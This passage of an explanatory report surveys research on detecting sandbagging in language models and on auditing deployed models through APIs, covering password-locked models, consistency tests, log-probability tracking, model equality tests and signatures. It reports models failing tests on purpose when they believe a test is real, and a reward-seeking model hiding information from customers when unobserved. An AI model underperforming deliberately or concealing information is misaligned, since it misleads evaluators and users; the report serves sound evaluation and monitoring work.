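The size of the gain doesn't reliably show how much a model was hiding either. The password raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by only 13 points, while the demonstration raised it by 35. The extra 22 points may have come from learning to use the tools better, which would also have helped an honest model.

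### Retraining on the wrong task

Oak's results also show why the demonstration has to come from a test on which the model underperforms. Greenblatt and colleagues found that retraining on one kind of problem often unlocked others, even when different passwords protected them. Similarly, after training on one science answer, Cedar gained 17 points on the capture-the-flag exercises and 41 at noughts and crosses. But Oak underperformed on only one kind of task, and training it on anything else made almost no difference to its performance on that task.

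This transfer is not evidence of sandbagging, because it also occurred in the reference model. A programming demonstration raised that model's reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did. The transfer would be evidence only if unlocking a sandbagging model improved it on every task, while teaching an honest model improved it only on the task it was taught.

The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had restored hidden abilities in some earlier studies. None of the models improved, and most test scores fell. The earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests, which may explain the difference.

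*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers retrain models on the same kind of task as the test, to remove any sandbagging without first trying to prove it exists. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, because a gain counts whether the model was hiding the ability or had never been prompted well. But the evaluator still won't know whether the model was trying to mislead anyone, which matters when deciding whether to trust it elsewhere.

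The recommendation may also be hard to follow. Perhaps nobody can write a perfect answer to an open-ended research problem, and training a reasoning model on another model's answers could disrupt its own way of reasoning. The evidence comes mainly from password-locked models, which may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags strategically. Such a model might perform well whenever its situation looks like training and go back to underperforming afterwards. If the evaluator uses reinforcement learning, the model might fail so consistently that there are no good attempts to reward.

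### Asking the same question in several ways

Outside evaluators can always vary their questions, even though they often can't change a model's weights. *Same Question, Different Lies*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a test called cross-context consistency, or C³. The evaluator asks the same question in several ways and measures how much the answers differ. The test doesn't require an answer key, examples of sandbagging or access to the weights.

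The idea is that real ignorance produces consistent errors. A model that has wrongly learned that sound travels faster through air than through water should give the same wrong answer however the question is phrased. A model that is hiding the correct answer has to make up an error each time, and may explain it by the density of water in one answer and by its temperature in the next. *Same Question, Different Lies* compares this to an employee who pretends to struggle to avoid getting more work. The employee's apparent difficulties are inconsistent, whereas a colleague who is really struggling has trouble with the same things every time.

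In its simplest version, C³ turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares answers by their cosine distance,

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the embeddings of two answers. The distance is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction, and it is larger for answers with less similar meanings. The test then averages the distances, and a high average is a sign of sandbagging.

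Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this approach caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They describe the problem as still open, but two other methods that use only a model's output had more basic faults.

The first was a lie detector trained on the embeddings of honest and deceptive answers. It caught 89% of deceptive answers when the honest and deceptive examples could come from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same one. The detector had mostly learnt to recognise which model wrote each answer, and could separate one model's honest answers from another's. In the second method, a trusted model rated how suspicious the answers were. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so it tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious whether or not the mistakes were deliberate. A weak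 but honest model would therefore look like it was sandbagging, as Yew did to the blue team.

C³ could make a similar mistake with a model that doesn't know the answer, because the model may guess differently each time, especially if it chooses its words partly at random. An evaluator would need to know how much the answers of honest models of similar ability vary. C³ could also make the opposite error, because a sandbagging model that had learnt to imitate a weaker one closely, as Cedar had, might copy its consistent mistakes. The blind test didn't include C³, so its performance on Cedar is unknown.

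### Formal and casual questions

An evaluator can also rephrase a question to change whether it looks like a test. A biology question might be worded formally, as in an exam, or casually, like a quickly typed message with lower-case letters and missing punctuation. Both versions need the same knowledge, so if a model does much worse on the formal one, it may be sandbagging because the question looks like a test.

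Comparing a model's answers to formal and everyday versions of the same questions works well in simple demonstrations. Leading models told to fail anything resembling a laboratory test, but to answer ordinary users correctly, do far worse on the formal versions. Without that instruction, they do about equally well on both. Like other experiments with instructed sandbagging, these provide little evidence of how often a model would sandbag without being told to.

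Small differences are also hard to interpret. If a model answers 200 questions in each style and gets about 70% right, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of up to about 4.6 percentage points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. Even a model that isn't sandbagging may score slightly higher in one style. Researchers who instruct a model to fail can remove the instruction and measure its normal gap, but an evaluator can't do this with a model that sandbags without being told to, and would have to estimate the normal gap from other models.

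The comparison is even harder to combine with a calibration check. A list of answer options alone can make a question look like a test, so the casual version needs to be open-ended. The evaluator then can't measure confidence from the probabilities of the options, and asking the model how sure it is might reveal that it is being tested.

### What the model believes about the test

All such comparisons depend on how the model interprets the situation. If it treats the casual questions as a possible test too, it may deliberately fail both versions, and the gap disappears. It may also answer normally throughout if it treats a supposedly dangerous test as fake.

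This second effect was strong in *Propensities Please*, the experiment in which a note presented ordinary questions as a test of dangerous abilities. The written reasoning of the model, Kimi K2.6, shows that before any retraining it doubted the note on half of the questions:

| What Kimi made of the note | Answered honestly | Failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted it | 47% | 3% |
| Accepted it | 2% | 40% |
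| Unclear or didn't notice it | 8% | 0% |

Kimi failed about 95% of the time when it believed the note and about 6% of the time when it doubted the note. An evaluator who saw only the overall failure rate would have underestimated how often Kimi sandbagged when it thought the test was real.

Retraining on synthetic documents removed nearly all of this doubt. Such retraining aims to change the model's beliefs about the test, unlike a correct demonstration, and it reveals sandbagging through a fall in performance instead of a rise. Kimi never sandbagged without the note, before or after the retraining, so the fall wasn't just general damage to its abilities.

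Such retraining could create a bad tendency instead of exposing one. The researchers checked for this in a related experiment on honesty, using a version of the open model GPT OSS 120B that other researchers had trained to seek rewards. They gave the model a chance to hide unwelcome information from a customer. When the prompt suggested that nobody was watching, it hid the information in 9% of cases before the retraining and 33% afterwards. The ordinary version of GPT OSS showed no such effect, which suggests that the retraining mostly exposed an existing tendency. But this check concerned honesty, and the sandbagging result comes from one model on one set of questions.

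The researchers also tested 13 open models, looking for any that behaved well only because they thought they were being watched. None did so reliably. The models recognised the tests, but most either behaved honestly for other reasons or misbehaved anyway. The researchers therefore had to create the behaviour themselves, mostly through prompts, and a model that developed it naturally might be harder to persuade. Failing to find sandbagging with this method doesn't rule it out, because the documents may not have convinced the model.

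## Can outsiders tell that a deployed model has been changed?

Most customers and regulators can only send a model questions through the provider's API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) and read the answers. They can't add noise to its weights or retrain it. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a regulator in this position. It has certified a model after a long safety evaluation and now has to check through the API that the public is still getting the same model.

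Providers change deployed systems, sometimes by accident. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

A regulator could ask the same questions every day and compare the answers word for word, but this would constantly raise false alarms. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several services with random word choice turned off. The answers never exactly matched those the same models gave on the researchers' own machines.

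Benchmark scores have the opposite problem, because they may hardly change when the model does. Cai and colleagues also tested quantised models, whose weights a provider has rounded to save memory. Quantising Llama-3-70B lowered its score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU from 78.17% to 77.84%. If that gap is real, the delay formula given earlier implies that a monitor would need nearly 290,000 fresh questions to detect it.

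### Asking for the same token every hour

Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, avoids both problems by measuring the model's probabilities directly. It works as follows:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. Depending on the provider, the reply lists between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect $N$ replies from each of the two periods to compare.
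3. If a token is missing from a reply, give it the lowest log-probability in that reply, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
5. Take the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

The result is the test statistic

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of different tokens seen and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in the two periods. If there are three tokens and their averages move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then $S=0.2$.

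$S$ is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, because log-probabilities vary slightly with the hardware and the other requests the server is handling. A permutation test shows how large $S$ can get by chance. It shuffles all $2N$ replies into two random groups, recomputes $S$, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the two periods probably differ.

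One token of output is usually enough to detect a change, because retraining or quantising a model tends to alter all of its weights, so even its response to the prompt "x" shifts a little. Longer prompts did only slightly better in tests. The main restriction is that the provider has to report log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) reported them. An endpoint is one model offered by one provider.

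### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, normally one day's replies with the previous day's. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An $S$ of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this rule excludes small changes.

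The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The team didn't follow every endpoint for the whole period, and the total observation time was 42.8 endpoint-years, which gives a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, and the 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had only 37 of the 189 endpoints and three of the changes. If those three providers served only closed models and the rest served only open ones, each open endpoint changed about 1.1 times a year on average and each closed one about 0.3 times. A provider can alter how it serves an open-weight model even though the published weights stay the same, so the model may be less stable than customers expect.

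The team asked some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders don't know how many of the 37 changes were real or what caused them. One, at the provider Chutes, was probably superficial, because the tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

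### How small a change is detectable

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They made some by retraining the model on between 1 and 512 examples, and others by deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to the weights. They then compared log-probability tracking with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, scored question by question, and with Model Equality Testing, which compares whole texts.

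| Method | Average AUC | Smallest deletion detected reliably | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% of weights or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | 0.878 | about 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

"Reliably" here means an AUC of at least 0.9. The costs are based on the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The small difference in average AUC between log-probability tracking and the benchmark could be chance, but log-probability tracking detected much smaller deletions and cost over 2,000 times less. It could also detect retraining on a single example. All three methods did worse when the researchers retrained the models with small adapters, which alter the weights far less.

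None of the altered models had a backdoor. Planting one by ordinary retraining takes many steps, so it would probably cause a visible jump if the monitor was already running.

A provider can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A dishonest provider could recognise the repeated "x" and send those requests to the old model.

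### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log-probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the most probable next token.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is. If the raw scores of the top two tokens differ by $\delta$, and no other token is close, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

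$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

at temperature $T$. With an exact tie, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises only from 50% to 50.25%, which is nearly impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of replies would reveal the change. If one token was clearly ahead from the start, the model would keep choosing it at low temperature, and the same small change would be invisible.

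Exact ties should be extremely rare, but near-ties behave like ties because computers round numbers and identical requests get slightly different scores. The auditor finds them by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a baseline, and three times each at every later check.

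The simplest test raises an alarm if a token appears in the baseline replies or the new replies but not both. If the model is still evenly split between two tokens, $n$ new replies will all be the same with probability $2\times(1/2)^n$, so the false-alarm rate is 25% with three replies and 0.2% with ten. If the model now always returns one of the two tokens, the test misses the change only if all 50 baseline replies happened to be that token, which has probability $2^{-50}$.

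Three replies to one prompt are too few, so the practical version measures how far the frequencies have moved on each prompt and averages this over the five prompts. On altered open models, its average AUC was 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of only 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For models retrained on a single example, the new method's AUC was 0.87.

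In a field trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To filter out brief noise, they counted a change only if the replies stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then far from it for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more of the changes may have been similar swaps.

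### Comparing whole texts

The tests above watch one token. A two-sample test can instead compare longer answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or with the API's own earlier answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare texts with a simple measure of similarity $k$, the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. If $P$ is the trusted source and $Q$ the API, the distance between them is

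$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are answers from $P$, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from $Q$. The name stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the API, but one answer from each matches at only 15. The distance, before any rescaling, is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. If the API served the same model in the same way, it would be close to zero.

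Gao and colleagues tried this test on models they had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). With 25 prompts, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected a median of 77.4% of the altered models. It also detected retraining on code when the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the subject of the retraining.

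Audits in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's weights at both of two standard levels of numerical precision, and eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

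Simpler features of the text can also reveal a change. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, count words linked to emotion, social status and other traits, then compare their distributions with a standard statistical test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Using five such prompts with 50 replies each, they detected nearly every full swap among 16 models, for between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools a model chooses, and distinguished all 630 pairs of models it tested.

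These tests are much weaker if the provider substitutes another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantised model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the quantised model, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual odd answers. The auditor runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model to measure how improbable the text is compared with what that model would normally write. The method then fits a single temperature to the whole batch, to account for differences in the provider's settings, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations from the expected value. When a tenth of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It never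 detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't audit a closed model.

### Allowing a tolerated amount of change

A regulator might not object to every small update. The test by Richter and colleagues therefore measures one behaviour at a time, such as toxicity, and lets the auditor decide in advance how much change to allow.

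A scoring program first gives each answer a number between 0 and 1. For each prompt, let $b$ be the score of the certified model's answer and $b'$ the score of the current model's. The auditor then bets that the two differ, starting with a capital of 1 and multiplying it each time by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated change. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores have become more or less common. The distance between the two models is the largest average value of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any permitted $\phi$ could achieve. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the top of the fraction averages at most $1+\epsilon$. This is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the guarantee for the earlier betting tests still holds, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at a capital of 20.

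Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and saved ten versions of each during the process. With its tolerance set to zero, the test caught nearly 80% of even the least altered Llama versions within 2,000 answers. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

They also suggest choosing $\epsilon$ by measuring how far a harmless change moves the scores. Changing Llama-3 8B's settings for random word choice moved its toxicity scores by 0.0038. They tried tolerances from that value upward, and at the low end of that range the test flagged all five versions of the model that they had retrained on unrelated tasks. In a separate translation experiment, they set the tolerance at 0.0072, the effect of adding worked examples to the prompt. The test then distinguished Llama from a much better translator in nearly every run after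 only 100 answers.

On questions with known answers, the score could also measure calibration, because each answer contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the Brier score. A regulator could then allow a small change in the Brier score and raise an alarm at a larger one. Richter and colleagues didn't try this. They warn that their test isn't designed for backdoors, and that nobody yet has a good way to score some behaviours, including sandbagging.

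### Why a direct test can be faster than a calibration check

A labelled calibration check needs more from both sides than most of these tests do:

| Method | What the provider has to return | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled calibration check | Answers and their confidence | An answer key and an earlier calibration figure |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities for one token | Earlier readings |
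| Border inputs | One token at temperature zero | Prompts with tied answers and earlier replies |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | A trusted copy of the model or earlier texts |
| Behavioural-shift test | Text | A scoring program and the certified model's answers |

Direct tests can also use more of the evidence. A calibration check reduces each answer to a confidence and a mark for right or wrong. If $g$ is any such summary of the output, then

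$$D(f_1^{g}\,\|\,f_0^{g})\le D(f_1\,\|\,f_0),$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the distributions of the full output before and after the change, and $f_0^g$ and $f_1^g$ are the distributions of the summary. Summarising can lose evidence but never add any. Since the best possible detection delay is inversely proportional to $D$, the best test on the full output is at least as fast as the best test on the summary.

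Reading a model's probabilities directly can reveal a change with far less data than checking its calibration. Suppose a model gives its chosen answers a probability of 0.50 and is right half the time. A change to the weights then raises the log-probability of each chosen answer by 0.1, so confidence rises to 0.55 while accuracy stays at 50%. An auditor who bets on right and wrong answers gains only 0.0056 nats of evidence per question, and needs about 1,660 labelled answers to reach the threshold of 9.21 used earlier. But if the log-probability on a repeated prompt normally varies with a standard deviation of only 0.05, each new reading gives 2 nats, and five readings are enough. The calibration check needs more data because whether a particular answer is right is largely a matter of chance, and direct readings avoid that source of noise.

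This advantage isn't guaranteed, because a practical test may waste much of the evidence in the full output. In the comparison on altered models, the algebra benchmark detected changes better than Model Equality Testing but cost more than twice as much. When the team later ran versions of both at temperature zero, Model Equality Testing did better.

A direct test also can't show whether the change matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance they measured and the difference in accuracy on programming problems ($R^2=0.39$). In one case, two versions of a model both solved less than 10% of the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish, a difference that an accuracy check would have mostly missed. Two models can also write quite different text and be equally reliable. After detecting a change, an auditor will need labelled questions to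 find out whether users can still trust the model's confidence.

### An alarm does not identify the cause

An intruder who retrains a model and a provider that installs new software can both change the log-probabilities, and $S$ may be the same size in each case. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate the two, since either can affect customers. Miao and colleagues warn that their test can't distinguish a substituted model from added search results, tools or hidden instructions. They can estimate which known model best fits the replies, but only if they assume that a substitution took place and that the substitute is on their list.

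The timing and size of a shift, and a comparison between providers, can suggest where to look for its cause. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a public website, Stability Arena, that records changes at different providers of the same model. If only one provider's version shifts, the cause is probably local to that provider. To learn more, an outsider usually needs information from the provider, such as Together AI's changelog.

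### Hashes and signatures

Someone who has the model's files can tell whether they have changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, with no need for statistics. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Finding another file with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

A hash is useful only if the auditor knows the correct one, so the developer signs it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this. The developer lists a hash for every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), then signs the whole list. A recipient checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used this method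 to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

The signature check has practically no false alarms and, unlike a statistical test, detects even the smallest change. But it only detects changes made between signing and checking. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, warns that an insider could tamper with a model after training and before publication, and recommends signing as early as possible. It also says that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. If someone plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data, the finished model's signature will still be valid.

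Signatures are also little help to a customer who has only API access, because the provider can hold a correctly signed file and serve something else. Hidden instructions can change a model's behaviour, as they did with Grok, without altering the signed weights.

Secure hardware can help close this gap. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and issue a signed statement of which code and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a small Llama model's throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by less than 3% with 64 at once. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to agree to offer the service.

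## How many alarms would be false, and what would they cost?

Most updates to a model are probably harmless. If tampering is rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the detector is good.

### One malicious update in a thousand

Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious updates and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 updates, 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or 8.3%. In general,

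$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of updates that are malicious (the base rate), $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-alarm rate.

Catching every malicious update would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9.1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. HTell, the image-classifier detector described earlier, caught 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean ones. At this base rate, only about 4.5% of its alarms would be real.

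A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. The table assumes both checks have the error rates above.

| Share of updates that are malicious | Alarms that are real, one check | Alarms that are real, both checks flag the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 45% |

Requiring both checks to agree lowers the detection rate from 90% to 81%. It is also hard to make the checks independent, because one harmless change can set off both. Rounding a model's weights, for example, can change both its calibration and its log-probabilities. If the second check also flags half of the harmless updates that the first one flags, only 14% of double alarms are real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Checking the developer's signature on the model's files is more independent because it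 doesn't use the model's output, but it can't detect poisoned training data.

The base rate also varies. A retrained model from an unknown person on the internet deserves more suspicion than a developer's own routine update, so the same alarm is more likely to be correct for the retrained model.

### Half a million tests

Frequent checks can produce many false alarms even when the false-alarm rate is low. The log-probability study described earlier included 189 endpoints. Checking that many every hour for 120 days would take 189 × 24 × 120 = 544,320 tests. Even if no endpoint ever changed, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 5,440 false alarms, or 45 a day.

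Many of these alarms would be repeats, because each hourly comparison reuses most of the previous hour's replies. If a typical false alarm lasted 12 hours, staff would still have about 450 separate episodes to investigate.

To average only one false alarm over the whole period, the monitor needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 544,000 per test. If the test statistic follows a bell curve, the threshold has to rise from 2.3 to 4.6 standard deviations above the average. By the delay formula given earlier, a CUSUM takes only about 2.9 times as long to detect a shift when its false-alarm rate is cut from one per 100 observations to one per 544,000.

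The same problem arises when an auditor compares many models on many question sets at once. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) before and after quantisation (rounding the weights) for eight models, five question sets and two levels of rounding, which gave 80 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 11 of them, but about four such results would be expected by chance. Six of the 11 changes were improvements.

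For their accuracy tests, Abbas and colleagues used Holm's correction, which makes the tests stricter as their number grows. With $m$ tests, the smallest p-value must be below $0.05/m$, the next below $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on until one fails. With 80 tests, the smallest must be below about 0.0006.

### Ordinary training changes calibration

These corrections limit false alarms caused by chance. They don't prevent false alarms when a harmless update changes a model's calibration, because the shift is real even though tampering didn't cause it.

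The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is a well-known cause of calibration shifts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that this training damages calibration even when accuracy improves.

Later work suggests why. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Raw models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, but many of the assistants made from them were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

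Their explanation starts from log loss. Suppose a raw model is 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its log loss, and training on log loss should produce such an easy improvement. Training that rewards preferred answers doesn't directly reward calibration in this way. Consistent with this explanation, a raw Mistral model and a version retrained on example conversations, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a third version also trained to prefer one answer over another in pairs.

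Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a common way to improve reasoning, can have a similar effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this training raised models' confidence and worsened their overconfidence. The models' ECE on mathematical problems was already above 0.3 beforehand.

Other updates improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised retraining restored well-calibrated confidence in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had gone through reinforcement learning. A sudden shift in either direction can therefore come from a routine update.

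### Rounding the weights

Providers often quantise a model without changing its name. The effect depends on the model and how coarse the rounding is. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that average confidence usually moved little but dropped more for some combinations of model and task.

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports much larger changes in two small Qwen models under a simulation of a simple form of rounding. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 raised ECE from 0.182 to 0.332 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 0.240 to 0.284 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 14.3 and 5.6 percentage points respectively. More careful rounding methods lose less at 4 bits, so these figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

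The smaller model also began to favour certain answer positions. Khan and colleagues measured how far its choices were from an even spread over A, B, C and D, on a scale from 0 (even) to 0.75 (always the same letter). The figure rose from 0.15 to 0.53, equivalent to choosing one letter 78% of the time and splitting the rest evenly. Models made to underperform showed the same kind of bias in the sandbagging experiments, so an auditor who checked only how often each letter was chosen could mistake a badly quantised model for a sandbagger. Averaging the quantised model's probabilities over four orders of the options cut its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09.

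A preference for one answer also explains the largest shift that Abbas and colleagues found. After rounding to 4 bits, the ECE of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, rose by 0.154 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones before or after rounding, but the share of questions it answered "yes" fell from 58% to 19%, although "yes" was correct for 62%. After Abbas and colleagues corrected for this preference, the model's ECE was 0.031 lower than before rounding. Most of the other changes were small, and in 68 of the 80 comparisons they could show that ECE had moved by less than 0.03.

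### Changes in hardware, prompts and traffic

A model's answers can change even when its weights and the questions stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type and number of chips and on how many requests the server handles together (the batch size).

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models under 12 combinations of these settings, always taking the most probable token. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another combination, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

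In a long chain of reasoning, one different word can lead to a different final answer. For a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the larger MATH500. Part of the difference is that each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on AIME'24 and fell to 0.12 points on MATH500.

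Other customers' questions can also change a model's answers. Abbas and colleagues tested a common 8-bit method whose results depend on which questions the server processes together. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the answers, compared with at most 0.6% for the unrounded models. In two of the six models, rearranging the batches changed more answers than the rounding itself did. A monitor that sends the same questions to an 8-bit service every day may therefore get different answers because the service is busier.

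Prompts also affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that raw models became underconfident on school mathematics when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. They measured confidence as the share of a model's attempts that reached its most common answer, so 30 attempts out of 50 would give a confidence of 0.6, but the most common answer was almost always right.

Changes in users' questions can also shift calibration, as changes in patients did for the kidney models. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of the questions are easy, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated. If users start asking easy and hard questions equally often, accuracy falls to 82.5% and ECE rises from 0 to 0.075.

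### Faults at the provider

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. The company eventually found three bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfigured server corrupted some output from three models. A compiler bug disrupted how Claude Haiku 3.5 picked its most probable tokens for almost two weeks.

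Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the Sonnet 4 bugs from August 5 to September 4, with the effect growing from August 29. A change-point monitor might have placed the start in late August, more than three weeks too late. The company says its own evaluations missed the degradation partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025).

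A similar episode in 2026 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to make the tool faster.
- On March 26, it released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful.
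- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Later tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

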